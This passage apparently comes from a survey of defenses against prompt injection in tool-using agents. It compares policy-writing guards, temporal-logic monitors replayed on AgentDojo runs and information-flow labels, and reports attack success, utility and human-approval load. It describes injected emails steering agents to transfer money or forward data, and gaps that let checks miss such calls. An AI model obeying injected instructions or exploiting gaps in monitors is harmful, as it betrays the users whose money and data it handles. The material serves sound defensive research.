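Approving every proposed update was safer than never updating, because updates can also narrow the policy. Only 6% of the updates expanded the policy, but this figure may understate a human approver's workload because the denominator includes proposals that changed nothing. It also doesn't measure how many tasks needed an approval. The human-review result assumes a careful reviewer who never gives unrestricted access to send_money and refuses to add a malicious address to the permitted recipients. A real reviewer might not recognize the address as malicious.

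Approving all updates is safe only if the model that writes them resists injections itself. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote the policies in the earlier tests, attack success was 2.1% without updates and about 19% with them. For Qwen2.5-72B, it rose from 2.5% to about 14%. The current version uses newer models to write the policies and reports attack success below 5% for all of them.

The model that writes the policy also affects utility. With GPT-4o as the agent throughout, replacing the policy writer with the smaller GPT-4o-mini raised the utility loss from 3.1 to 16.5 points. The rule language and enforcement stayed the same, so the extra loss came from the rules GPT-4o-mini wrote.

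Other researchers have measured much lower utility for Progent, and the update setting may be part of the reason. On AgentDyn, whose tasks require the agent to adapt along the way, *AutoDojo* reports benign utility of 6.7% for GPT-4o-mini with Progent and 1.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With two defenses that only change the prompt, the same models completed 37% to 40% of the tasks. But *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), a study of guards that adapt to attacks, notes that Progent's released adapter for AgentDyn disables updates by default. Anyone who kept that default tested a policy that was written before the agent had read anything and never updated, on the tasks where updates matter most.

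*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents another guard, adapted Progent's released code and ran it on AgentDojo. Benign utility was 60.8%, or 59 of the 97 tasks. Attack success was 3.8%, the same as in the earlier tables for Progent without updates. The comparison includes no undefended run, so the 60.8% can't be converted into a utility cost.

### Fixed rules and rules written for the task

Progent's rules differ from a blanket "no transfers" rule in two ways. They can refer to arguments, and a model writes them for the task at hand. Either feature can exist without the other. The tool filter also fits its restrictions to the task but ignores arguments, and a fixed rule can refer to arguments but apply unchanged to every task.

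*aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a fixed rule about arguments in AgentDojo's Banking environment, which let the agent send money only to payees on a list of known accounts. With two recent models, benign utility fell from 100% to 80% because the rule blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. Both models resisted every attack without the rule, so it had no measured benefit. The test used 20 pairs of user tasks and attacks. If one blocked payment lowered the score by 20 points, the pairs probably covered only about five different user tasks.

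*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) compared fixed and task-specific policies. Its system, Conseca, uses a language model to write a policy from the user's request and data that the developer trusts, such as email addresses and folder names. For each command, the policy specifies whether the agent may use it, what its arguments must look like, and why. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the sample policy allows messages only from Alice, the current user, to addresses at work.com, with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbids deleting any email. Unlike Progent, Conseca keeps the same policy for the whole run.

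An agent based on Gemini 1.5 Pro attempted 20 tasks with files and email, five times under each policy. The security test used a planted email that asked the agent to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee.

| Policy | Tasks completed, of 20 | Blocks inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no command that changes anything | 0.0 | Yes |
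| Written for the task | 12.0 | Yes |

Every task required the agent to write something, so the restrictive policy stopped all of them. Under the policies written for each task, the agent completed about as many tasks as under the permissive policy, with utility falling by 10 points and 9 points respectively. The task-specific policies also blocked the forwarding, except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. They therefore permitted or forbade the same call depending on the user's request, which neither fixed policy could do.

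The test is small and uses tasks the researchers wrote. It does not isolate the effect of fitting rules to the task, because Conseca's policies also contain argument conditions, while both fixed policies refer only to kinds of action. Tsai and Bagdasarian attribute the lost tasks to blocked steps that were not strictly necessary, such as creating an empty summary file before writing to it. The agent often failed to find another way to proceed. The researchers expect more difficulty with requests such as carrying out the tasks in a manager's email, because Conseca must write its policy without reading the email.

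## Replaying recorded AgentDojo runs under coarser and finer rules

When researchers compare two guards in live runs, as in the tests of Progent and the tool filter, the model may act differently each time, so part of any difference in completed tasks is due to chance. Kekatos and colleagues avoided this problem by checking which of the about 36,700 recorded runs that come with AgentDojo would have broken a given rule, instead of running an agent. Coarse and finer rules are applied to exactly the same calls, so any difference between their results comes from the rules. However, a replay shows only when a rule would have fired, not what the agent would have done next.

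### From recorded calls to typed events

A script reads a run's tool calls in order and classifies them by keywords in the tool names. It recognizes five classes of risky action: destroying data, disabling a protection, committing money, sending data out, and changing a setting or device. For example, it classifies a call as sending data out if the tool name contains "send_email" or "share". It records an approval event if the name contains "confirm", "approve" or "consent", and records no event for calls that only read data.

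In one run from STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks that build up harm over several calls, the agent calls `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The script drops the two reading calls, leaving an approval followed by a destructive action, so a rule requiring approval before deletion does not fire. Another STAC run reduces to a single export with no prior approval, so the corresponding rule fires.

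The rules are formulas in metric first-order temporal logic. "First-order" means a rule can use a variable for any payee or object, and "metric" means it can limit the time between two events. MonPoly, an existing monitoring program, takes a log of events and a formula describing a violation, and reports every point in the log where the violation occurs. On STAC, MonPoly flagged the final harmful step in 347 of the 483 runs (71.8%). The researchers' own checker and two other monitors flagged the same 347. This agreement shows that the software applies the formulas correctly, but not that the script sorted the calls correctly or that the rules are good.

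### Results for the five generic rules

Kekatos and colleagues first wrote one rule for each class of risky action, without tailoring any of them to AgentDojo. The financial rule fires when this formula is true:

$$\mathrm{financial}(a)\land\neg\blacklozenge\,\mathrm{approved}(a)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $\land$ means "and", $\neg$ means "not", and the black diamond is the ONCE operator. The formula describes a financial action with no earlier approval. The other four rules replace "financial" with another class.

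The main test used GPT-4o's runs without a defense. The attacker succeeded in 1,931 of 6,680 attacked runs, and at least one rule fired on 1,354 of those, a detection rate of 70.1%. For the harmless runs, the corresponding figure is the benign firing rate:

$$\text{benign firing rate}=\frac{\text{harmless runs on which at least one rule fires}}{\text{all harmless runs}}=\frac{36}{123}=29.3\%$$

The 95% confidence interval is 22.0% to 37.8%. Across the 22 sets of undefended runs that come with AgentDojo, the benign firing rate ranged from 16.7% to 34.8% and the detection rate from 48.4% to 91.7%.

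The GPT-4o average hides large differences between environments. These rates are for all five rules together:

| Environment | Benign firing rate | Detection of successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 79.2% | 97.4% | 40.1% |
| Workspace | 21.7% | 62.9% | 19.9% |
| Slack | 15.4% | 63.9% | 60.9% |
| Travel | 11.1% | 16.5% | 9.3% |

In Banking, users and attackers both want to move money, so rules about types of action fire on nearly everything. The rules rarely fire in Travel, but they are still imprecise there. The keyword list includes "book_" but not "reserve", so a tool named for reserving a hotel would produce no event, whether the user or an attacker requested the reservation. Some attacks also involve no risky call. The goal of one Travel attack in Debenedetti and colleagues' benchmark is only to make the agent recommend a particular hotel, and *Securing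 AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) notes that several of the attacks AgentDojo counts as successful only alter text.

The detection figures may also overstate how well the rules catch attacks, because a firing on any call in a run counts as a detection, and an attacked run usually contains the user's task as well as the attacker's. In Banking, where the rules fire on 79.2% of runs with no attacker, some of the 97.4% detection rate is probably due to the user's own payments. The early-warning figure has the same limitation. A rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks, but the call that triggered it may have been part of the user's task.

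### Comparing rules by likelihood ratio

A rule can raise its detection rate simply by firing more often. To account for this, Kekatos and colleagues divide detection by benign firing, which gives the positive likelihood ratio:

$$LR^{+}=\frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{benign firing rate}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that a rule fires equally often on successful attacks and on harmless runs, so its firing carries no information. The five rules together score 2.40. Separately, they differ:

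| Rule | Detection | Benign firing rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying data | 15.9% | 4.1% | 3.91 |
| Disabling a protection | 0% | 0% | – |
| Committing money | 26.8% | 13.0% | 2.06 |
| Sending data out | 27.9% | 10.6% | 2.64 |
| Changing a setting or device | 16.2% | 6.5% | 2.49 |
| Any of the five | 70.1% | 29.3% | 2.40 |

The rule about destroying data has the best ratio but finds fewer than one in six attacks. The ratio therefore can't replace the two rates, and a guard's owner also needs to know how common attacks are. If one run in 100 contained a successful attack, then with the rates for all five rules, about 2.4% of the flagged runs would contain one. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that these rules could help people choose which runs to review but are too imprecise to block calls automatically.

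The result was weaker on R-Judge, a set of agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The rules fired on 23.6% of the 301 unsafe records and 16.3% of the 270 safe ones, a ratio of about 1.4. Many of the unsafe records involve harmful content, such as bad advice, that cannot be detected from the type of call.

### Why a firing is not a failed task

The 29.3% is not a utility cost, since an agent may recover from a block or may have been failing the task anyway. The replay does set a ceiling on the loss, however. Let $F$ be the set of harmless runs on which a rule fires, $C$ the set of runs that the agent completed without a guard, and $N$ the number of harmless runs. If the guard changes nothing until a rule fires, it can spoil only runs that are in both sets, so

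$$\text{utility cost}\le\frac{|F\cap C|}{N}\le\frac{|F|}{N}.$$

The fraction on the right is the benign firing rate. The middle fraction is a tighter upper limit, and a replay could report it without running an agent, because AgentDojo's files record whether the agent completed each task. The utility cost has no similar lower limit, since it could be zero if the agent recovers from every block, or negative if a block prevents a mistake. These limits hold for the recorded runs, and results from a new live test would also vary by chance.

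### Rules that check the payee or recipient

Kekatos and colleagues then refined two of the rules. In Banking, the finer rule is the one from the supplier example, which fires only on a transfer to a payee absent from earlier account data:

$$\mathrm{transfer}(p)\land\neg\blacklozenge\,\mathrm{knownPayee}(p)$$

The Workspace version is triggered by an email to an address that no earlier tool result had listed in a field such as "sender", "participants" or "shared_with". In both versions, the script extracts these values from labelled fields with a fixed text pattern, which the researchers chose before looking at the attackers' accounts and addresses.

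The next table compares single rules in single environments, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Environment and rule | Detection | Benign firing rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, any transfer | 79.2% [75.7, 82.3] | 44.0% [26.7, 62.9] | 1.80 |
| Banking, transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% [66.1, 73.6] | 24.0% [11.5, 43.4] | 2.92 |
| Workspace, any email or other export | 42.5% [38.3, 46.8] | 15.2% [7.6, 28.2] | 2.79 |
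| Workspace, email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% [35.1, 43.5] | 10.9% [4.7, 23.0] | 3.61 |

In Banking, the payee condition removed five of 11 false alarms but also lost 53 of about 456 detections. In Workspace, the recipient condition removed two of seven false alarms and lost 17 of 220 detections. Both conditions removed a larger share of false alarms than of detections, but there are few harmless runs and their intervals are wide.

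These rates are not comparable with those for all five rules. The benign firing rate for all five rules in Banking is 79.2% (19 of 24 runs), which is coincidentally also the detection rate of the transfer rule alone. The transfer rule's benign firing rate is 44.0% (11 of 25 runs). The five-rule figures cover one fewer run because they exclude a benign run with no tool calls.

The refinements help less when a guard enforces the whole rule set, as it normally would. With both finer rules in place, the benign firing rate over all four environments fell from 29.0% to 24.2%, and detection fell from 69.9% to 69.4%. (The starting figures differ slightly from those above because this comparison includes runs without tool calls.) A harmless run that no longer triggers the payee rule still counts as a firing if it triggers another rule, such as the one about changing settings. Reducing the false alarms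 of a whole rule set therefore requires knowing which runs trigger only one rule.

### What the paired tests establish

Both Banking rules checked the same 25 harmless runs, so their results can be compared run by run. The coarse rule fired on 11 runs. The finer rule fired on six of those and no others, which is five fewer.

The exact McNemar test considers only the runs whose outcome changed. It calculates how likely such a lopsided split would be if each change had an equal chance of going either way. When all $n$ changes go in the same direction, the two-sided probability is

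$$p=2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^{n}.$$

Five changes give $p=0.0625$, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the two changes in Workspace give $p=0.5$. Kekatos and colleagues therefore pooled the harmless runs of all the models in AgentDojo's collection. In Banking, 75 of 700 runs changed ($p\approx5\times10^{-23}$), and in Workspace 37 of 1,376 did ($p\approx1.5\times10^{-11}$), again all in the same direction.

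These tiny p-values are less impressive than they look. The finer rule is the coarse rule with an extra condition, so it can never fire where the coarse rule does not. Runs could therefore change in only one direction, and any six changes would have been enough to bring the p-value below 0.05. The test confirms that the refinement removes some firings, which five changed runs had already shown, but it does not measure how many.

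The pooled runs are also not independent. The 700 Banking runs appear to be 28 sets of the same 25 tasks, and some sets come from the same model with different defenses. If a task calls for a payment to someone already in the records, most models that attempt it will produce the same change. The number of distinct tasks behind the 75 changes isn't given, but it is probably at least six, because the largest reduction for any one undefended model was 24 points, or six of 25 runs. If there were exactly six, a test that counted each task once would give $p=0.03$.

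Pooling is more useful for estimating the size of the effect. The 75 changes amount to a reduction of 10.7 percentage points, about half of GPT-4o's 20-point reduction. For Workspace, the pooled reduction is 2.7 points, compared with 4.3 for GPT-4o. Across the 22 undefended sets, the payee rule lowered benign firing in 20 and left it unchanged in two, with a median reduction of eight points. The benefit therefore extends beyond GPT-4o, though it was unusually large there. These results don't show how the rule would do on other banking tasks. One could estimate that uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the tasks, keeping all the models' runs of each task together.

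### Attacker goals among the harmless runs

Kekatos and colleagues describe a harmless run as one user task with no injection, and count 123 of them for GPT-4o. But AgentDojo has only 97 user tasks. The task counts of Debenedetti and colleagues suggest where the others came from:

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Sum | Harmless runs in the replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 25 | 25, or 24 with tool calls |
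| Slack | 21 | 5 | 26 | 26 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 27 | 27 |
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 46 | 46 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 124 | 124, or 123 with tool calls |

The figures 26 and 27 are the numbers that fit the paper's percentages and total, though the paper does not print them. The match in every environment suggests that the harmless runs include each attacker goal once, given to the agent as an ordinary request.

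AgentDojo does run attacker goals in this way. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that the benchmark tests each goal alone as a user task to see whether an agent can achieve it. Such a run has no injection, so it could pass the replay's filter for harmless runs. A public listing of AgentDojo results provides weaker evidence. Its 1,081 items equal the total of the later version's 949 attacked cases, 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals. These counts suggest that the 123 runs include attacker goals, but only the individual run files could confirm it.

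If the inference is right, the benign firing rate probably overstates over-blocking. Attackers usually want the agent to send or change something, and the generic rules target those actions. One attacker goal in Banking, for example, is to move $30,000 to a given account in smaller amounts. A firing on such a request is little evidence that legitimate work was lost.

The size of the error depends on how many of the 27 attacker goals triggered a rule. If $f$ of them did, the rate for real user tasks would be about

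$$\frac{36-f}{97}.$$

The rate for real tasks would be 16.5% if 20 of the 27 attacker goals triggered a rule ($f=20$), and 37.1% if none did ($f=0$). It would be below the reported 29.3% if at least eight did, which seems likely.

The attacked runs support the same conclusion. The rules fired on 938 (19.8%) of the 4,749 runs in which the attack failed. The agent was presumably working on the user's task in most of these runs, so the figure roughly indicates how often ordinary tasks trigger the rules. It is imprecise because an attack can also make an agent abandon its task before it reaches a risky call.

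The gain from the payee rule may be larger than reported. An attacker's account should not appear in the earlier records, so both Banking rules would fire on a transfer to it. The five runs that changed were therefore probably all real user tasks, which would make the reduction five of 16, or 31 points instead of 20.

### Errors in sorting the calls

All these rates depend on the script classifying each tool correctly. Kekatos and colleagues checked this by labelling 54 tools by hand, without looking at the results. The script's class matched their main label for 47 tools (87.0%). When they replaced the script's classes with the hand labels, detection rose from 70.1% to 79.9%, but benign firing also rose, from 29.3% to 43.9%. The script's keywords had missed some risky tools, which made the coarse rules look more lenient than they are. In a stricter version that ignored any tool fitting several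 classes, detection was 69.0% and benign firing was 26.0%.

The likelihood ratio is about 1.8 for the hand labels and 2.4 for the keywords, so more accurate sorting made the rules worse at separating attacks from harmless runs. One would expect this if the type of action is a poor guide to harm, since users and attackers both rely on the tools that the keywords missed.

Small mistakes in the keyword list also had large effects. The list originally included "ack", meant to match tools that acknowledge something, but those letters also occur in "slack". The script therefore treated 595 calls to invite or remove Slack users as approvals, and each one stopped the rules from firing for the rest of its run. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection in the Slack environment from 40.3% to 63.9%. The keyword "transaction" made the script count looking up past transactions as a financial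 action. Correcting that lowered the overall benign firing rate from 32.5% to 29.3%. The researchers found these errors after they had finalized the list and seen results, and they report the figures from before and after each correction.

### Missing approvals and timestamps

The generic rules are coarser in practice than as written. AgentDojo gives users no chance to approve a proposed action, so none of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs has an approval event, and the exception for approved actions never applies. A list of forbidden keywords would give the same results. The 29.3% therefore measures the effect of banning risky types of action, and is weak evidence of how often a rule requiring approval would interrupt users who can give it.

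Kekatos and colleagues examined the effect of missing information by starting with the type of action and adding one kind of information at a time. They did this for the transfer rule in Banking:

| Information available to the rule | Detection | Benign firing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Type of action | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Also the payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Also whether the payee's details answered a lookup by the agent | 70.0% | 24.0% |
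| Also approvals | No result: no approvals in 1,545 runs | No result |
| Also timestamps and the state of the account | No result: no timestamps | No result |

The payee accounts for all of the measured improvement. Two rules can fire equally often on harmless runs but differ greatly under attack, so the benign firing rate is not enough to choose between them.

Without timestamps, a replay also can't test rules with time limits. To demonstrate one such rule, the researchers wrote short logs. The rule allows an export only if the user consented within the previous 24 hours. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. These results show that the language can express the rule, but not how often the rule would interrupt real work.

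To make such tests possible, Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for every event: the time, the actor, the tool, the type of action, the object, the recipient, the source of the data, the approval, the session, the state before the call, the state after it, and how far to trust the data's origin. AgentDojo's traces always name the tool, but they identify a recipient or payee in only 38.8% of runs and an object in only 36.4%. The software that runs a benchmark has all twelve values when the agent calls a tool, so recording them would take little extra work.

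An approval field would still be empty in a benchmark that gives the user no chance to approve anything. On τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, a simulated user talks with the agent throughout the task, and the agent must get confirmation before changing data. Kekatos and colleagues found words granting permission before such a change in 1,039 of 1,980 recorded runs (52.5%). In STAC, the user gave permission before the harmful step in only three of 483 cases. Replaying approval rules on τ-bench could therefore give a meaningful benign firing rate, but it could not show how many attacks the rules would stop, because τ-bench contains none.

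## Counting human approvals as well as completed tasks

AgentDojo gives users no chance to approve anything, so Kekatos and colleagues could not test approval rules on it. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) got around this by assuming that users approve every call in a task the agent completes, and counting how often the agent would have had to ask for approval. An overly strict guard then causes interruptions instead of failed tasks. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, argue that earlier studies made strict guards look worse than they are by leaving approvals out of the comparison.

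### Labels for trust and secrecy

The guards in this study use information-flow control, which tracks where data came from instead of judging what it contains. Each piece of data carries an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (secret, public, or a list of the people who may read the data).

Anything the agent derives from labelled data inherits the strictest label. One untrusted source makes a result untrusted, and one secret source makes it secret. With reader lists, only people who may read every source may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article about adding labels to coding and office agents, gives the example of a user, Alex, whose agent reads two emails. One is from Priya and contains sales figures. The other is from Marco, who may not see the figures yet. The people who may read a reply that draws on both emails are

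$$\{\text{Alex},\text{Priya}\}\cap\{\text{Alex},\text{Marco}\}=\{\text{Alex}\},$$

so the agent can't send the reply to Marco on its own authority. It could do so if Priya had copied Marco in on the first email.

A language model reads its whole context (the conversation so far, including tool results) before it proposes a tool call, and it is hard to tell which parts influenced the proposal. By default, the guard therefore gives the call the combined label of the entire context. After the agent reads one email from an outsider, all its later calls count as untrusted, even those unrelated to the email.

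Two policies use these labels. "Trusted action" allows a call only if the agent chose it in a trusted context. "Permitted flow" allows the agent to send data $d$ to a set of recipients $R$ only if all of them may read it:

$$R\subseteq\mathrm{readers}(d).$$

Calls to consequential tools, such as send_money, must satisfy the trusted-action policy. Calls to most tools that send information, such as email, can satisfy either policy. Calls without consequences, such as most reads, always go ahead.

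The guard's atomic proposition here is "the agent had read nothing untrusted when it chose this call". A transfer passes if the user types in an account number and asks the agent to pay the rent, but it fails if the agent has to read the inbox to find the supplier's invoice, whether the payee is the supplier or a stranger. The proposition distinguishes transfers that a blanket ban would treat alike, but it does not depend on whether the payee is in the account records.

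### Two measures and a five-task example

Kolluri and colleagues let every call that failed its check go ahead and recorded that a person would have had to approve it. Let $v_i$ be the number of such calls in task $i$, $C$ the set of tasks that the agent completed, and $n$ the number of all tasks. The two measures are:

$$\text{human-in-the-loop load}=\sum_{i\in C}v_i$$

$$\text{TCR@}k=\frac{|\{i\in C: v_i\le k\}|}{n}$$

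The load is the total number of human approvals across completed tasks. TCR@$k$ (task completion rate at $k$) is the share of tasks that the agent completes with at most $k$ approvals per task. TCR@0 counts only tasks completed without any approvals, and TCR@∞ is ordinary benign utility, which AgentDojo's utility functions already measure.

Suppose an agent attempts five tasks, and two different guards check the same runs:

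| Task | Completed? | Requests if the guard asks about every consequential call | Requests if the guard checks labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report last month's spending | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Pay the rent to an account the user typed in | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Pay the supplier's invoice from an email | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Do three jobs listed in a colleague's email | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Book a hotel recommended on a web page | No | 4 | 4 |

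The load is 0 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 for the first guard and 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 4 for the second. With the first guard, TCR@0 is one task in five (20%), TCR@1 is 60% and TCR@3 is 80%. With the second guard, which uses labels, TCR@0 rises to 40% and the other two figures stay the same.

Kolluri and colleagues don't count the four requests in the failed task, because in most failed runs the agent kept repeating calls that failed the check, and a user would probably have stopped it. The load therefore understates how many requests a user would see.

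### Four agents on AgentDojo

The study compares four agents. Basic asks the user about every consequential call. Basic-IFC asks only when a call fails its policy check, and uses one label for the whole context.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* introduced FIDES, which keeps untrusted data out of the agent's context by storing it in variables and showing the agent only their names. The agent can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, or have a second model with no tools summarize the contents into another variable. Either way, its context stays trusted. If the agent has to read the data to decide what to do next, as when a user tells it to follow the instructions in a file, it can reveal the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted. About 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks depend on untrusted data in this way.

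Prudentia adds three things to FIDES. Its prompt explains the labels and each tool's policy, so the agent can predict which calls will need approval. The agent must write a plan before it reveals a variable. The agent can ask the user to endorse the data, which changes the label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs that each need a consequential call, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. In the five-task example, endorsing the colleague's email would reduce the load from four to two.

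The table gives averages over five runs. Completion rates are percentages, and the load is the number of approvals in one run through all the tasks.

| Model | Agent | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR@∞ | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Basic | 24.3 | 54.4 | 62.5 | 48.2 |
| o3-mini | Basic-IFC | 35.5 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
| o3-mini | FIDES | 50.1 | 60.8 | 64.3 | 18.8 |
| o3-mini | Prudentia | 59.1 | 66.1 | 69.8 | 16.4 |
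| o4-mini | Basic | 32.8 | 62.9 | 70.1 | 48.6 |
| o4-mini | Basic-IFC | 42.5 | 66.0 | 70.1 | 34.6 |
| o4-mini | FIDES | 53.2 | 68.5 | 75.7 | 36.8 |
| o4-mini | Prudentia | 59.4 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 19.2 |

With o3-mini and no approvals, Prudentia completed more than twice as many tasks as Basic. The 34.8-point gap shrinks to 11.7 points if the user will answer one approval request per task, because many AgentDojo tasks contain only one consequential call.

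Some statements in the paper's text don't match these figures, which come from its appendix. The text reports that TCR@0 rises by 9.7 points from Basic to Basic-IFC and by a further 10.7 with FIDES, without specifying that these gains are for o4-mini. For o3-mini, the gains are 11.2 and 14.6 points, followed by 9.0 for Prudentia. The text also says Basic-IFC and FIDES reduce the load by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, which is true only for o3-mini. For o4-mini, the factors are 1.4 and 1.3, and FIDES needed slightly more approvals than Basic-IFC, though it also completed more tasks.

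The appendix also has results for two models that the text hardly discusses. With GPT-4o, Prudentia did worse than FIDES: its TCR@0 was 42.5% against 50.3%, and its load was 23.8 against 7.8. With GPT-5, its advantage was much larger than in the paper's headline figures, with a TCR@0 of 72.7% against 57.1% and a load of 7.3 against 41.3. Kolluri and colleagues observe that reasoning models handle hidden variables better than GPT-4o does. Prudentia's long prompt and extra planning also make it more expensive to run. With GPT-4o, an average task cost 3.9 to 6.3 cents, depending on the environment, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for Basic-IFC.

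TCR@0 only estimates the effect of a blocking guard, because no calls were actually blocked in these runs. The estimate seems close, at least for GPT-4o. When *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* tested FIDES with real refusals, the agent completed about 52% of tasks (weighting each environment by its number of tasks), compared with the 50.3% estimated here.

### Which steps change the rule and which change the agent

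Only the first step in the series from 24.3% to 59.1% tests the effect of a finer rule. Basic and Basic-IFC have identical TCR@∞ values for all four models, which suggests that the researchers scored the same runs under two rules. If so, the gain of 11.2 points with o3-mini comes entirely from replacing the condition "this call is consequential" with one that also depends on labels.

Moving to FIDES makes the labels more detailed, because each field of a tool result can have its own label. But it also changes the agent, which gets a new prompt, works with variables it can't read and can consult a second model. These changes affect TCR@∞, which rose slightly with o3-mini but fell from 72.2% to 56.3% with GPT-4o, even though every call went ahead in both cases. Moving to Prudentia leaves the labels as detailed as before, and its gain in TCR@0 comes from better planning. The option to endorse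 data can't contribute to that gain, because each endorsement counts as a request to the user and TCR@0 allows none.

FIDES also benefits from a gap in the policies, which Kolluri and colleagues took from the earlier FIDES study. For tools such as send_money, these policies check whether the agent chose the call in a trusted context but ignore the labels on the arguments. FIDES can therefore have the second model extract an account number from an untrusted invoice and then pay that account without human approval. With Basic-IFC, the same payment needs approval. Some of the increase in TCR@0 probably comes from calls like this, whose arguments an attacker could have altered.

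The number of approvals also depends on which data fields are labeled untrusted. AgentDojo doesn't include these labels, so *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. If it labeled more fields untrusted to be safe, its users would face more approval requests. It could instead base its labels on what it can authenticate, such as sender addresses that a mail server has verified.

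### How much of the reported loss comes from the comparison

According to Kolluri and colleagues, earlier studies, including their own group's work on FIDES, compared unlike quantities. They allowed the guarded agent no approvals (TCR@0) but let all of the unguarded agent's calls go ahead (TCR@∞). In the five-task example, this method would compare 40% with 80% and report a 40-point loss, even though the guarded agent completes the same four tasks as the unguarded one if a user answers its requests.

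The objection is sound, but it does not account for all of the reported losses of up to 30%. Let $B_k$ be TCR@$k$ for the unguarded agent and $G_k$ the same for the guarded one. The reported loss then has two parts:

$$B_\infty-G_0=(B_\infty-G_\infty)+(G_\infty-G_0).$$

The first bracket is the loss that remains when both agents have unlimited approvals. The second is the share of tasks that the guarded agent completes only with approvals, and the objection applies only to this part.

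The earlier FIDES study tested FIDES with its policy checks on and off, so the loss from the checks can be separated from the loss from hiding data. Switching the checks off has the same effect as a user who approves everything. GPT-4o completed 81.9% of tasks without a guard, 61.0% with FIDES but no checks, and 51.8% with the checks on (averages weighted by number of tasks). About 21 of the 30 points lost therefore come from hiding data, and only nine from the checks. The researchers found that GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the second model properly. The reasoning model o1 lost 19 points in total, 16 of them from the checks. The objection thus explains less than a third of the loss for GPT-4o but most of it for o1.

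The newer results for FIDES show the same pattern:

| Model | Unguarded, TCR@∞ | FIDES, TCR@0 | Apparent loss (points) | FIDES, TCR@∞ | Loss with unlimited approvals for both (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2 | 50.3 | 21.9 | 56.3 | 15.9 |
| o3-mini | 62.5 | 50.1 | 12.4 | 64.3 | −1.8 |
| o4-mini | 70.1 | 53.2 | 16.9 | 75.7 | −5.6 |
| GPT-5 | 72.3 | 57.1 | 15.2 | 78.9 | −6.6 |

For the three reasoning models, the loss disappears when both agents have unlimited approvals. For GPT-4o, most of it remains.

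The policy checks alone can still reduce utility substantially. CaMeL also hides untrusted data from the planning model. When Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran it on AgentDojo's Banking tasks for *The LLMbda Calculus*, switching on its policy checks halved its utility. *Flowsh* (2026), which tracks labels for agents that use a command line, reports a similar concentration of losses. Without approvals, its agent completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data.

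An approval can allow such a task to be completed only if someone is there to give it. For an agent that works overnight, a request for approval is as bad as a block, so TCR@0 is the right figure for the guarded agent. Comparing it with TCR@∞ shows how many tasks the owner loses by guarding the agent.

### Results on WASP

Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents. It has 84 attacked cases on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Prudentia needed no approvals in any of them, and no attack succeeded. The table compares these results with Basic's.

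| Model and site | Basic, tasks completed | Prudentia, tasks completed | Basic, average approvals | Basic, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, GitLab | 72.9% | 72.9% | 3.65 | 14.6% |
| o3-mini, Reddit | 25.0% | 58.3% | 1.08 | 61.1% |
| o4-mini, GitLab | 64.6% | 72.9% | 3.06 | 25.0% |
| o4-mini, Reddit | 36.1% | 63.9% | 1.00 | 52.8% |

The text claims higher task completion for Prudentia with every model and site, but completion is tied for o3-mini on GitLab. The gains elsewhere are plausible because hidden instructions can't distract the agent. Attack success here includes any run in which an injection diverted the agent, even if the attacker did not achieve their goal.

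Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, but the benchmark's tasks made that easier to achieve. WASP combines its attacks with only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither requires the agent to read what other people wrote. Prudentia could hide all of that text and still see the "Upvote" button, which the researchers had labelled as trusted. Basic-IFC, with one label for the whole context, would have had to ask about every consequential click, just like Basic. WASP therefore shows how many approvals detailed labels can save when a task doesn't depend on untrusted data, but it doesn't measure the savings on tasks that do.

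### When people approve without checking

On AgentDojo, the researchers treat all four agents as equally secure because they assume a person would refuse any call caused by an attack. Shi and colleagues make a similar assumption when they test Progent with a careful human reviewer. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that frequent requests cause confirmation fatigue, in which users approve calls without considering them, but their measures do not count these mistakes.

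Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an idea of how often people may approve actions they should refuse. Claude Code users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most prompts are probably harmless, so this figure alone proves little. But Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

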